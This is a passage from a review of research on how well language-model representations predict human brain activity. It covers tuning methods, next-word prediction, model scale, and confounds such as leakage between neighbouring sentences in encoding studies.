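Their entailment network is the most relevant to the question of transfer because it came from the Sentence-BERT family, whose developers designed it to produce reusable sentence vectors. Its match with the brain was among the weakest for people reading the Pereira sentences. If designing for transfer improved the match, this network should have done better than the ones tuned for narrow tasks.

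The ranking changed when Oota and colleagues used recordings of 82 people listening to a story of about six and a half minutes. Entailment, paraphrase and summarisation now predicted brain activity best. Oota and colleagues suggest that listening engages people more deeply than reading and so favours more complex tasks. But the two datasets also differ in their participants, texts and brain regions, and BERT received up to ten sentences of the story at once, but only single sentences from the Pereira dataset. BART's architecture could also explain why summarisation did well.

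### Tuning without changing the network's weights

If narrow tuning worsens the match by overwriting what the network learned in pre-training, prompt-tuning should do less damage because it leaves all the original weights unchanged. It learns a set of extra vectors, placed in front of the input at each layer, that steer the network towards the task.

Sun and Moens (2023), in *Fine-tuned vs. Prompt-tuned Supervised Representations*, used full fine-tuning and prompt-tuning to adapt BERT to ten tasks, then decoded the resulting vectors from the scans of the same five readers. Full fine-tuning did not significantly outperform prompt-tuning on any task, and prompt-tuning was clearly better for shallow parsing, sentiment and emotion. For half of the tasks, however, tuning brought no significant improvement over the original BERT.

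Prompt-tuning may give better decoding than full fine-tuning just because it preserves more of what BERT learned in pretraining. In Sun and Moens's data, prompt-tuned vectors stayed closer to those of the original BERT, and this closeness explained 35% of the variance in decoding accuracy in the language network. The three tasks with the worst decoding after full fine-tuning (question answering, shallow parsing and semantic role labelling) produced vectors with zero or negative correlation with the original ones. Sun and Moens argue that prompt-tuning resembles human learning more closely, because people don't rebuild their whole language network to learn one new task, but their data support the simpler explanation, which doesn't require people to learn in a similar way.

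In *Tuning in to Neural Encoding*, Sun, Zhang and Moens (2023) tested this explanation more directly in Chinese, using brain recordings from 12 people who had each listened to about five hours of stories. They tuned a Chinese relative of BERT to each of eight tasks and predicted brain activity from its vectors. Compared with the original network, tuning improved the predictions for only two tasks, named entity recognition and a keyword task, and made them significantly worse for five. For tasks that worsened the predictions, they also tried tuning only a quarter, half or three quarters of the weights. The predictions generally got worse as they changed more weights.

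The table compares the results of the four studies for the tasks that recur.

| Tuning task | Decoding, 2019 | Encoding, reading, 2022 | Decoding, 2023 | Encoding, Chinese stories, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | worse than original | weak | among the worst | no clear change |
| Entailment | worse than original | weak | intermediate | worse than original |
| Sentiment | worse than original | weak | intermediate | – |
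| Coreference | – | best | among the best | worse than original |
| Named entities | – | among the best | among the best | better than original |
| Shallow parsing | – | among the best | worst | – |
| Semantic roles | – | among the best | among the worst | – |

Shallow parsing and semantic role labelling did well in encoding and badly in decoding, on the same five readers and with similar training data. This difference would make sense if tuning adds information that the scans do not reflect. But the choice between encoding and decoding can't explain all the results, because the Chinese study also used encoding and found that most tuning did harm. Coreference, the best task for the English sentences, was harmful for the Chinese stories.

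Named entity recognition is the only task with good results in every column of the table where it appears, but it was among the weaker tasks when Oota and colleagues used recordings of people listening to a story. Sun and Moens suggest that the brain represents detailed information about concepts, which tasks of this kind also require. A less interesting possibility for the Pereira sentences is that the task does well because each passage is about a particular thing, so a network that represents things and names clearly will separate the passages well.

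### Tuning a network on brain recordings

The training task can also be to predict brain activity. In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned BERT to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel one word at a time. They used fMRI recordings from nine people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from eight. MEG measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces and tracks changes millisecond by millisecond.

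The researchers added a layer to BERT that predicted each brain image from the 20 words before it. In the baseline, they trained only this layer. In the tuned version, they then trained all of BERT's weights as well. They trained on three of the chapter's four parts and tested on the fourth. The tuned version predicted fMRI activity better, especially in language areas.

The improvement carried over to other people. Schwartz and colleagues tuned BERT on the reader whose activity was easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted only a new output layer for each of the others. The frozen network still did better than the original BERT, so at least some of what it learned in tuning applied to other readers. It may still have learned something specific to the novel, since everyone read the same chapter.

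They did not include a version tuned on mismatched brain data, which would have shown how much the recordings themselves contributed. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) includes such a control for networks that process recorded speech. Networks tuned on shuffled scans matched the brain much less well than the original networks did, so the gain from tuning depends on having the right scans. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that tuning on several people at once improved the match by up to 50% and cut the data needed from each new person to a fifth.

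Tuning on brain recordings did not noticeably harm BERT's other abilities. Schwartz and colleagues tested two of their tuned networks on the GLUE language tasks. On a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy rose from 89.0% to between 91.5% and 91.7%. On sentence similarity, the correlation with human ratings fell slightly, from 0.897 to between 0.886 and 0.893. The other changes were mostly small and went in both directions.

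Training BERT to predict the brain scans of a few people reading one chapter improved its match with the brain without making it less useful, even though such a specialised task would be an odd choice for building a general encoder. A narrow task therefore doesn't have to damage a network, provided that learning it draws on a broad range of information about the text.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* supports this with the reverse experiment. Merlin and Toneva trained networks to match the brain less well. They trained control networks the same way, but with the scans in shuffled order. On more than 200 tests of linguistic knowledge, the altered versions of BERT and Llama did significantly worse than the controls. The results for GPT-2 were weaker, just short of significance on one set of recordings and inconsistent on the other.

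Removing everything in a network that predicts brain activity also removes much of its information about words and meaning. The resulting loss of linguistic competence shows that the brain match and the language tests rely on some of the same information. Merlin and Toneva go further and conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but their result doesn't establish that resembling a brain makes a network competent.

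### Instruction tuning and model size

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with a suitable answer. One common dataset has 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks. If narrow tuning damages the model's match with the brain, broad tuning like this might improve it.

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* compares 8 language models with 17 instruction-tuned versions on three sets of fMRI recordings. Instruction tuning raised encoding scores by 6.2% on average, and by 6.9% on the Pereira data. Part of the gain came from further training. When Aw, Montariol and colleagues tuned a Llama model on the same examples with the instructions removed, its score still rose, but less than with the instructions. The tuned models were no better at predicting how long people take to read each word.

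The improvement was also uneven, with some of the larger models, including some from the Llama family, gaining little or nothing. Aw and colleagues suggest that these models were already close to the noise ceiling. Model size mattered far more than tuning, as its very high correlation with brain match in the study indicates.

A later study by Gao and colleagues (2025), cited in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also casts doubt on the effect. Two instruction-tuned Llama models predicted readers' brain activity no better than the original models of the same size. This fits the small gains for Llama in the earlier study. Broad tuning may help smaller models a little, but there is no good evidence that it helps large ones much.

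### Models specialised by cognitive domain

All the studies so far test whether tuning improves the match with the brain as a whole or with the language network. But the brain is specialised, so a specialised model might match one part better and another worse. Sourati and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with "expert" versions of three language models (Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4). Each model had separate experts for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content.

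They made the experts in two ways. The first was a prompt, such as an instruction to act as an expert in spatial processing and focus on locations, distances and movement. The second was fine-tuning a small set of added weights on text from the domain. They limited the fine-tuning so that the models stayed almost as good at predicting ordinary text.

For each domain, they identified the brain regions that published studies most reliably associate with it. They then ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted activity inside those regions than outside them. The main score is

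displacement = (K + 1)/2 − (1/K) Σᵢ rankᵢ

where K is the number of experts and rankᵢ is the position of the matching expert for region i. With six experts, chance gives 0 and a perfect result gives 2.5.

The matching experts ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. The highest score was 1.56, for prompted Llama models on data from three people listening to stories. In that case, every region's matching expert ranked first or second. On the Pereira sentences, all three sets of prompted experts scored significantly above chance, but none of the fine-tuned sets did.

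Any change to a model could shift which regions it predicts best, so Sourati and colleagues built five families of control models:

- models with random, untrained additions to their weights
- six models fine-tuned on the same mixture of all the domains
- models with prompts about irrelevant expertise, such as the anatomy of zebra stripes
- models fine-tuned on text in unusual styles, such as pirate English
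- models that received a domain's vocabulary but no instruction

For Llama, the experts scored above the 95th percentile of every relevant control distribution. Across all models, they scored above the 95th percentile of the models fine-tuned on mixed data in 14 of 18 combinations. The models trained on unusual styles differed from each other almost four times as much as the experts did, but their differences did not correspond to the brain regions. Vocabulary alone was a stronger baseline. The prompted experts scored higher than it did in seven of nine comparisons, and both exceptions were Qwen models.

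Specialised models, or experts, match their corresponding brain systems slightly better than other experts do. Averaged over all 62 people, the matching expert's correlation inside its region was higher by 0.0006 to 0.0014. These scores compare experts only with each other, so they do not show that a spatial expert predicts spatial areas better than the original model. In the largest dataset, turning Llama into experts changed its prediction accuracy over the whole brain by no more than 1%, which was not significant.

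This result is a reason to be cautious about the earlier comparisons, because a score averaged over the whole brain can stay the same while a model gets better in some regions and worse in others. Sourati and colleagues suggest this is why Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from instruction tuning.

### General and narrow training

Training a network on a narrow task often makes it match the brain less well. Gauthier and Levy found this in English with decoding, and Sun, Zhang and Moens found it in Chinese with encoding. Tuning didn't change the network's architecture or vector size, so neither can explain the decline. To this extent, the contrast Gauthier and Ivanova drew between general and narrow models holds up.

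The evidence gives much less support to the idea that the aim of transfer explains the contrast. Training on scrambled paragraphs improved decoding, although nobody intended it to produce a more useful encoder. Tuning on brain recordings also improved the match, while the entailment network designed for transfer did poorly on the Pereira sentences. Gauthier and Levy did not measure how well their tuned networks transferred to other tasks, so their results can't establish a link between transfer and decoding.

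Whether tuning preserves what a network learned in pre-training explains more of these findings. Pre-training gives a network broad information about words, things and topics. Tuning worsens the match when it overwrites that information, and can improve the match when the new task relies on that information. On this account, entailment training helped InferSent because InferSent started with so little information, and harmed BERT because it overwrote some of the larger amount BERT had already learned. The account still doesn't predict which tasks will help, as the conflicting results for coreference show. But it does give a reason to look at pre-training rather than tuning, and BERT and the language models tested here were pre-trained mainly by predicting words.

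## Next-word prediction as a general-purpose objective

A language model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it. Training minimises

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of words. After "better late than", for example, the loss is low if the model gives "never" a high probability. Researchers usually report perplexity, which is exp(loss). A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely words.

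Skip-Thought was trained with the same form of loss, but all the information it used to predict the neighbouring sentences had to pass through one sentence vector. A language model has no such bottleneck and isn't designed to produce sentence vectors. Language models still replaced the earlier encoders, largely because they can be trained on almost any text without labels. To predict words well, a language model also has to capture parts of speech, topics and which expressions refer to the same thing, as Antonello and Huth (2024) point out in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* Engineers found that adapting such a network to a new task often worked better than training one from scratch, and neuroscientists began using the same networks to predict brain activity.

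### Taking a sentence vector from a language model

A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer. GPT-2 Small, for instance, has 12 layers that each produce 768 numbers per token, so a sentence of 12 tokens yields 144 vectors. Researchers have to decide which of them represents the sentence.

GPT-2 computes each word's vector from that word and the words before it. In "the nurse thanked the doctor", the vector for "thanked" would be the same if the nurse had thanked a porter. Many researchers represent a sentence by the vector of its last token, because only that vector depends on the whole sentence. The drawback is that the network also uses this vector to predict what comes next. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens represents the words more evenly, but it includes vectors that depend on only the first few words. Unlike an average of GloVe vectors, this average differs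 between "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse", because GPT-2's vector for a word changes with the words before it.

How well a model matches the brain also depends on the layer. Early layers stay close to plain word vectors and the last layers to a prediction of the next word, while the layers in between usually match best. Schrimpf and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best one for each model. They also checked the results by choosing the layer on one part of the data and testing it on another, because trying every layer gives deep networks more chances at a high score. Other researchers fix the layer in advance; *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025), for example, uses the second-to-last layer.

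### The 2021 comparison of 43 models

Schrimpf and colleagues compared word vectors such as GloVe, recurrent networks such as Skip-Thought, and transformers, including the BERT and GPT families. Besides the Pereira data, they used electrode recordings from the brain surfaces of five people reading 52 sentences one word at a time, and fMRI scans of five people listening to stories about five minutes long. The largest GPT-2 did best overall. It came close to the noise ceiling on the Pereira data and the electrode recordings, but reached only 32% of the ceiling on the stories, perhaps because stories depend on longer contexts.

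They then tested whether models that predict words better also predict brain activity better. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last layer to choose the next word of Wikipedia articles from a vocabulary of 50,000. Across the models, performance on this test correlated with brain score at r = 0.44. The relation held within each of the three kinds of model. It was significant in each of the two fMRI datasets but not in the electrode recordings. None of the GLUE tasks, which include judging grammaticality, sentence similarity and entailment, correlated with brain scores.

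A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variance in brain score. If the 43 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.65. Many of the models are versions of the same few networks, so the interval should be wider. Schrimpf and colleagues report that the difference between next-word prediction and the GLUE tasks is highly reliable, but their test overstates the certainty because it treats 1,000 resamplings of the same models as separate observations.

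Next-word performance also correlated with how well the models predicted the time people take to read each word (r = 0.67).

#### Why GloVe did worse than in 2018

GloVe did poorly on all three datasets while Skip-Thought did well, although Gauthier and Ivanova had found the two about equal. The results probably differ mainly because Gauthier and Ivanova used decoding rather than encoding. Averaged word vectors represent topics well, which is enough for a good mean rank in decoding, but encoding also tests whether they account for any part of the response that depends on how the words combine.

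Skip-Thought's vectors are also much longer than GloVe's, but length alone doesn't produce a high score. Schrimpf and colleagues gave every word a random vector as long as the largest GPT-2's, and these vectors predicted on average less than 15% of what could be predicted. The models' scores also held up when the researchers compared distances instead of using regression.

### Two explanations for the match

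Schrimpf and colleagues took their results as evidence that the brain's language system is tuned to predict upcoming words, which would help it work out meaning efficiently. This fits predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. On this view, language models match the brain because both have the same objective.

Antonello and Huth offer another explanation, which is that predicting words is one of several ways to discover useful features of language, and a network that discovers them will match the brain whatever its objective. This revives the 2018 suggestion that reusable representations are the ones that resemble the brain's, but the network need not be designed for reuse.

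They also object to the logic of the first explanation. If the brain represents some feature, models with that feature should match the brain better, other things being equal. But it doesn't follow that the brain has every feature the best-matching models share.

#### Testing transfer against prediction

To compare the explanations, Antonello and Huth tested 97 representations from word vectors, language models, translation models and networks that label words or phrases. They measured how well each representation predicted the fMRI responses of five people who listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They also measured how well a linear regression could predict the next word from each representation.

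Their measure of general transfer comes from Antonello, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations*. It works like this:

1. For each representation, a linear network compresses GloVe vectors of the text into 20 numbers, keeping the information that best predicts the representation.
2. Another linear map tries to predict each of the other representations from those 20 numbers.
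3. The representations compete in pairs. If A predicts a target more accurately than B does on 75% of the test samples, A scores 0.75/0.25 = 3 against B.
4. The average over all opponents and targets is the representation's generality score.

Every representation gets the same 20 numbers, so long vectors have no direct advantage.

Encoding performance had a correlation of 0.847 with next-word prediction and 0.864 with generality, a difference that was not significant. It also had a correlation of 0.780 with how well a representation transferred to one layer of an English-to-German translation model, although none of the participants spoke fluent German. Such a correlation is not enough to reveal the brain's objective, because the same reasoning would imply that English speakers process language in order to translate it into German.

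Antonello and Huth acknowledge that these correlations don't prove their own explanation either. Most of the 97 representations are layers of only seven networks, so they are far from independent, and a high generality score mainly reflects transfer to other language and translation models. The score also covers only what a linear map can extract from GloVe vectors, because the first step starts from them.

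The generality score measures how much a representation shares with other representations. Benchmarks such as GLUE and SentEval instead test whether it supports a few judgements that people have labelled, and performance on them showed no clear relation to brain match. The results for the 97 representations therefore support a revised version of the 2018 suggestion, in which overlap with many other representations matters more than success in applications.

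#### Comparing layers of GPT-2

Comparing layers within one network gives stronger evidence against the prediction account. In GPT-2, next-word prediction improves almost steadily towards the last layer, but encoding performance peaks between 60% and 80% of the way through the network and then drops sharply.

Some brain areas might still resemble the last layer. To find out, Antonello and Huth fitted one regression to the best layer of GPT-2 Small (the ninth), one to the last layer (the twelfth) and one to both together. The variance that only the last layer explains is

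unique(12) = R²(9 and 12) − R²(9)

They found no significant unique contribution from the last layer anywhere in the cortex. The average contribution was slightly negative because adding the last layer's features made the combined regression slightly less accurate on new stories.

This result is compatible with a brain optimised for prediction. GPT-2 was trained only to predict, yet its middle layers hold features useful for many purposes, and a brain with the same objective could resemble those layers. The twelfth layer is computed from the ninth, so it contains the same information, arranged differently to suit choosing the next word. The result shows that fMRI responses don't resemble that arrangement. Antonello and Huth find it plausible that the brain predicts at a more abstract level than single words, but they ask what observation could then count against the theory. They treat their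 results as a reason not to use encoding scores as evidence for predictive coding, rather than as evidence against it.

### Larger models and longer training

If better prediction makes a model more like the brain, larger language models, which predict better, should match the brain better. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, tested this with models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters and three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories. Encoding performance rose by about 15% up to 30 billion parameters and then levelled off. The average gain was 4.4% for every tenfold increase in model size. That rate would give a rise of only about 10% up to 30 billion parameters, but the average probably includes the largest models, which had stopped improving. Tenfold more brain data improved performance by 122%.

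They suspect that the regression causes the plateau. It receives four copies of each vector, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, to allow for the slow blood response. The model with 30 billion parameters therefore gives the regression 28,672 numbers per brain image, fewer than the roughly 33,000 images available for training. The next larger model gives it 36,864, more than the number of images.

Newer models reach a plateau much earlier. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* reports that models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters predict brain activity reliably worse than those with 3 billion, but that even larger models do little better. Model size matters most in brain areas that combine information, such as the angular gyrus, and less in the temporal lobe's language areas.

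Even the gains among smaller models may come from longer vectors. To remove this advantage, AlKhamissi and colleagues took 128 units from every model, choosing them with the same test that researchers use to find the language network in a brain. They tested eight Pythia models, which had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same text, on five sets of brain recordings. The average brain score of the fully trained models was lower at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

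#### Brain match during training

The Pythia developers published each model at different stages of training, so AlKhamissi and colleagues could compare 34 stages. They also held out whole topics or stories when fitting the regression. On the Pereira data, trained models scored half as high with this split as with a random split of sentences.

At first, the models matched brain data no better than untrained networks, which reached about half the score of trained ones. The match began to rise sharply after about 128 million tokens, peaked between 2 and 8 billion, and then levelled off or declined, although training continued to about 300 billion. Brain scores correlated strongly with next-word performance up to about 2 billion tokens, but the correlation then faded. The match with people's reading times followed a similar course, and in the larger models it correlated negatively with brain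 scores late in training.

Another model, SmolLM2, shows how long the plateau can last. Its average brain score stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 of the ceiling while its training grew from 250 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The ceiling could explain this only on the Pereira data, where the model's score was already about 1. On one set of spoken stories, the score never exceeded 0.05.

Less text may be enough. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Hosseini and colleagues found a nearly maximal match after training on 100 million words, an amount a child could realistically encounter. The Pythia models had barely begun to improve at that point. A likely reason is that a model trained on only 100 million words sees them repeatedly, whereas the Pythia models had seen that much text only once. Hosseini and colleagues also used only the Pereira data.

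During the early rise, the models seem to learn mainly the rules of language. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested grammar, for example by checking whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. Performance on these tests levelled off after about 4 billion tokens and tracked the brain score more closely than performance on tests of world knowledge and reasoning did. Similarly, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the left hemisphere's advantage over the right in encoding scores appears during training together with grammatical ability, not with knowledge or reasoning. The pattern recurred in two other languages.

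Results from late in training rule out a simple version of the first explanation, in which every improvement in prediction brings a model closer to the brain. But the brain may be optimised for prediction and still predict words less well than a modern language model. Models would then stop becoming more brain-like once they outperform people, which is how AlKhamissi and colleagues interpret their results. The second explanation has a similar problem, because scores on knowledge and reasoning tests kept rising after the brain match had levelled off. Becoming useful for more tasks therefore didn't improve the match either. A generality score for each stage of training would be a better test, but AlKhamissi and colleagues did not compute one.

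### Observations that could separate the explanations

#### Activity before a word begins

If the brain predicts words, it might represent a word before the person hears it. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues found signs of this in electrode recordings of people listening to a story (*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, 2022). GloVe vectors of upcoming words predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the words began. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King used scans of 304 listeners and combined a language model's representation of the current text with representations of future words (*Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, 2023). According to Antonello and Huth, adding future words gave a small but significant improvement in such studies.

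Neighbouring words carry information about each other. Someone who knows that the next word is "Holmes" can guess that the current word is "Sherlock". A regression can therefore predict the brain's response to "Sherlock" from the vector for "Holmes", even if the brain is not predicting the next word.

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether dependencies within the speech itself could explain why a word's vector predicts brain activity before the word is heard. They first reproduced this effect in MEG recordings and confirmed that it is stronger for predictable words. Then they replaced the brain data with the sound of the speech, which can't anticipate upcoming words. The vectors still predicted the sound that came before each word, and did so better when the word was predictable.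 The effect in the sound persisted after they removed repeated word pairs, and also after they removed from each word's vector everything that the previous word's vector could predict linearly. The brain may still predict upcoming words, but these recordings don't show that it does.

#### Holding prediction constant

If the match between model and brain depends on more than prediction, some of it should remain in a comparison that controls for differences in predictive ability. Merlin and Toneva (2022) attempted such a comparison in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, using three versions of GPT-2 and brain scans of eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter. They measured how much the match fell when they scrambled the word order of the model's input. Scrambling leaves the words themselves unchanged, so the drop must come from poorer prediction or from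 lost information about how words combine.

Merlin and Toneva then tuned the models on other parts of the chapter, stopping when scrambling hurt word prediction as much as it had in the original models. They subtracted the original models' loss in brain match from the tuned models' loss, which should cancel the effect of prediction. A difference remained in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, two areas involved in language. The subtraction works only if brain match rises linearly with predictive ability, and the correlation between them was 0.61. They also point out that their method can show what information the trained networks contain, but not whether the training objective matters.

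*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* comes closer to separating the explanations. Reducing BERT's brain match harmed other language skills but left word prediction largely intact, and networks tuned towards the brain did better on language tests than the controls. Here, brain match went together with broader linguistic ability, as the second explanation predicts. However, the effect was weaker in GPT-2, which predicts the next word as the theory requires.

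#### Changing the objective

The most direct test is to train the same network from scratch with different objectives. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with small two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. One learned to predict the next word, another to judge grammaticality from labelled examples, and a third to do both. They also scanned 102 adults on the first of seven days of learning the same language. The participants judged whether sentences were grammatical and were told after each answer whether they were right.

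The prediction network uniquely explained a larger share of brain activity than any other network did, even though the participants were doing the grammaticality task. It matched brain activity significantly better than the others in 8 of 12 brain networks. Its maps of where it matched the brain were also much more stable, correlating at about 0.86 across ten training runs from different random starting weights, compared with about 0.12 for the grammaticality network. Another network learned the grammaticality task from rewards and reached about 96% accuracy, but showed no significant match to brain activity.

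The brain patterns associated with the grammaticality network were more useful than those associated with the prediction network for predicting how well individuals would do on new sentences on day seven. Adding the grammaticality patterns to early behaviour raised the correlation with later performance from 0.27 to 0.43, while adding the prediction patterns did not improve it significantly.

These results favour prediction over one alternative, but we would expect that under both explanations. Predicting every word requires much more information about the language than judging grammaticality, which takes only a yes or no. To separate the explanations, a test needs an equally demanding alternative, such as translation, and should measure how well each network's representations transfer to others. Schrimpf and colleagues already called for controlled comparisons of training objectives in 2021,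 but thought that retraining many models on many tasks would take too many resources.

Such a comparison would still only show which objective makes a network resemble the brain. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the MEG study, Antonello (2026) argues that encoding results are correlational and that establishing whether the brain learns by prediction will also require causal experiments.

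## How high scores can arise without shared language processing

A brain scan partly reflects how long a sentence is, where it comes in a passage and how alert the reader was at that moment. A model whose vectors vary with any of these will score above chance, even if it has nothing else in common with a reader. A better score therefore doesn't necessarily show more shared content between a model's vectors and the brain's response, as the case for universal encoders assumes it does (premise 3).

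In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured how much such things matter in the three sets of recordings behind the 2021 comparison of 43 models. The same five researchers extended the analysis to more than 40 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). A 2025 preprint of that paper was titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*.

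### Leakage between neighbouring sentences

Scans taken close together resemble each other, whatever the person is reading. Attention rises and falls, the scanner's signal drifts, and the blood response to one sentence may not have faded when the next appears eight seconds later. The filter used on the Pereira recordings removes changes slower than 200 seconds, so it leaves fluctuations within a passage, which lasts only about half a minute. The sentences of a passage also appeared together every time, so averaging the three scans of each sentence leaves part of the fluctuation shared by sentences in the same passage.

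This resemblance is a problem when researchers split sentences at random between training and testing. If 80% of the 384 sentences are in the training set, more than 99% of the test sentences share a passage with at least one training sentence. The regression can then predict the response to a test sentence from the responses to training sentences in the same passage, which is known as leakage.

Suppose that one voxel responds to three passages as follows, and that the differences between passages come only from the reader's alertness.

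| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accordion | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Piranha | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Butterfly | 8 | 7 | 9 |

A model can get an excellent score even if it ignores the words and only marks which passage a sentence belongs to. A lightly penalised regression on these markers predicts roughly the average training response from the same passage. If the researcher holds out sentence 3 of each passage, the predictions are 5.5, 1.5 and 7.5. The true responses are 4, 3 and 9, so the correlation is 0.85.

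If the researcher instead holds out the whole butterfly passage, its marker never occurs in training and gets no weight. The model then predicts 3.5, the average of the six training responses, for all three butterfly sentences, so it explains none of the variation.

Random splits raise a language model's score in a similar way. Sentences about accordions have similar vectors, so the ridge prediction for one of them depends heavily on the scans of the others, including their shared fluctuation.

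Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline on this principle, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It gives similar vectors to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated vectors to different passages, without using the words of the text. With random splits, GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 and the best model of 2021, did not significantly outperform OASM on any of the three sets of recordings. OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the Pereira data, over 50% in the electrode recordings and nearly all of it in the spoken stories. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories, OASM necessarily scored zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

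Some of what OASM predicts is probably a response to language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic as well as being presented close together in time. Random splits can't separate the effects of topic from those of timing.

Leakage also changes which layers match the brain best. On the Pereira data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers did best with random splits, while its middle layers did best with passage-wise splits. Layer scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.86 depending on the method used to extract the sentence vector.

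Passage-wise splits can also let the regression train on a wider range of topics, an advantage claimed for random splits. Hadidi and colleagues put at most one passage per topic in each test set, so the training set always contained other passages on the same topic.

Brain recordings from continuous stories have the same problem. *LITcoder* (2025), which describes a software library for encoding studies, reports that random splits inflated scores on two story datasets. The library can instead hold out continuous blocks of time and discard the scans at the edges of each block, because those scans still resemble the training scans next to them.

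### The 2021 results with whole passages held out

Hadidi and colleagues then repeated Schrimpf and colleagues' main comparisons without leakage. Among the 34 models that take context into account, the best-known result, the correlation between next-word prediction and brain score, was not significant in any of the three datasets. It became significant only when they added two static word-vector models, which score poorly on both measures. With 34 models, the test would probably have detected a correlation as strong as the 0.44 reported in 2021.

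The apparent superiority of the GPT-2 family also disappeared, which depended on the choice of sentence vector as well as the split. Schrimpf and colleagues used the last token's vector, which suits GPT-2, but models like BERT read in both directions and can spread information about the sentence over all their tokens. On the Pereira data, GPT-style models significantly outperformed BERT-style ones in 51.1% of pairings with the last token's vector, even with passage-wise splits, but in fewer than 10% with the average or sum of all the token vectors.

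Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models with high scores on one dataset tended to have high scores on the others, and took this as a sign that the results were general. Hadidi and colleagues found the same consistency in every comparison when they used random splits. After they removed leakage and left out static word vectors, it remained in only one of nine comparisons, so the agreement between datasets had come largely from the leakage they shared.

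One result did hold. Models that take context into account still predicted brain activity better than static word vectors in all three datasets.

### Sentence length, position and word rate

Holding out whole passages doesn't remove properties that recur in every passage. For instance, each passage has a first and a last sentence, and a longer sentence gives the reader more words to read in the same four seconds. In the electrode recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word through a sentence. In fMRI recordings made during stories, part of the signal depends on how far the story has progressed, especially in the first 100 seconds.

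Language models incidentally carry information about a sentence's position and length. GPT-2 adds to each token a vector that depends only on the token's position in the text, so the third sentences of different passages have partly similar representations. When researchers sum token vectors to represent a sentence, the result also reflects its length, because a step inside each layer gives the token vectors a positive average, and these averages add up with each token.

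To see how much of a model's score such features could explain, both studies used variance partitioning. They fitted one regression to the simple features, one to the model and one to both together, and calculated

share accounted for = 1 − [R²(both) − R²(simple)] / R²(model)

If the model explains 3.0% of the variance, the simple features 2.5% and both together 3.3%, the model adds 0.8 percentage points to what the simple features explain. That is 27% of the model's 3.0%, so the simple features account for the other 73%. An ordinary ridge penalty would put the simple features at a disadvantage because it penalizes large weights. A single number such as sentence length needs a large weight to have much influence, while the model's 1,600 numbers can have a large combined influence with small weights. The researchers therefore gave each set of features its own penalty.

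Feghhi and colleagues added features one set at a time. The table shows the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that these features accounted for with passage-wise splits.

| Features | Pereira, experiment 2 | Pereira, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| + word senses (the two meanings of "mouse", for example) | 86% | 93% |
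| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

In absolute terms, GPT2-XL explained 3.2% of the variance in experiment 2 and 3.7% in experiment 3, while length and position alone explained 1.3% and 3.1%. The results for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, were very similar.

In the 2026 study, position, word rate (the number of words per sentence or per scan) and GloVe vectors accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the Pereira data. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% in the electrode recordings and nearly 100% in the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved predictions for about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and for none of the brain regions in the story data. The percentage for the stories is unstable, however, because GPT2-XL explains almost nothing in that dataset when whole stories are held out. Feghhi and colleagues found that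 it did no better than chance.

These shares measure overlap and don't show what the brain is responding to. Many Pereira passages begin by defining their subject and then describe its parts or uses, so a sentence's position partly indicates what kind of information it contains. The team that made the electrode recordings interpreted the rise in activity as the gradual construction of the sentence's meaning. Even a feature as simple as word position could therefore be a proxy for real language processing.

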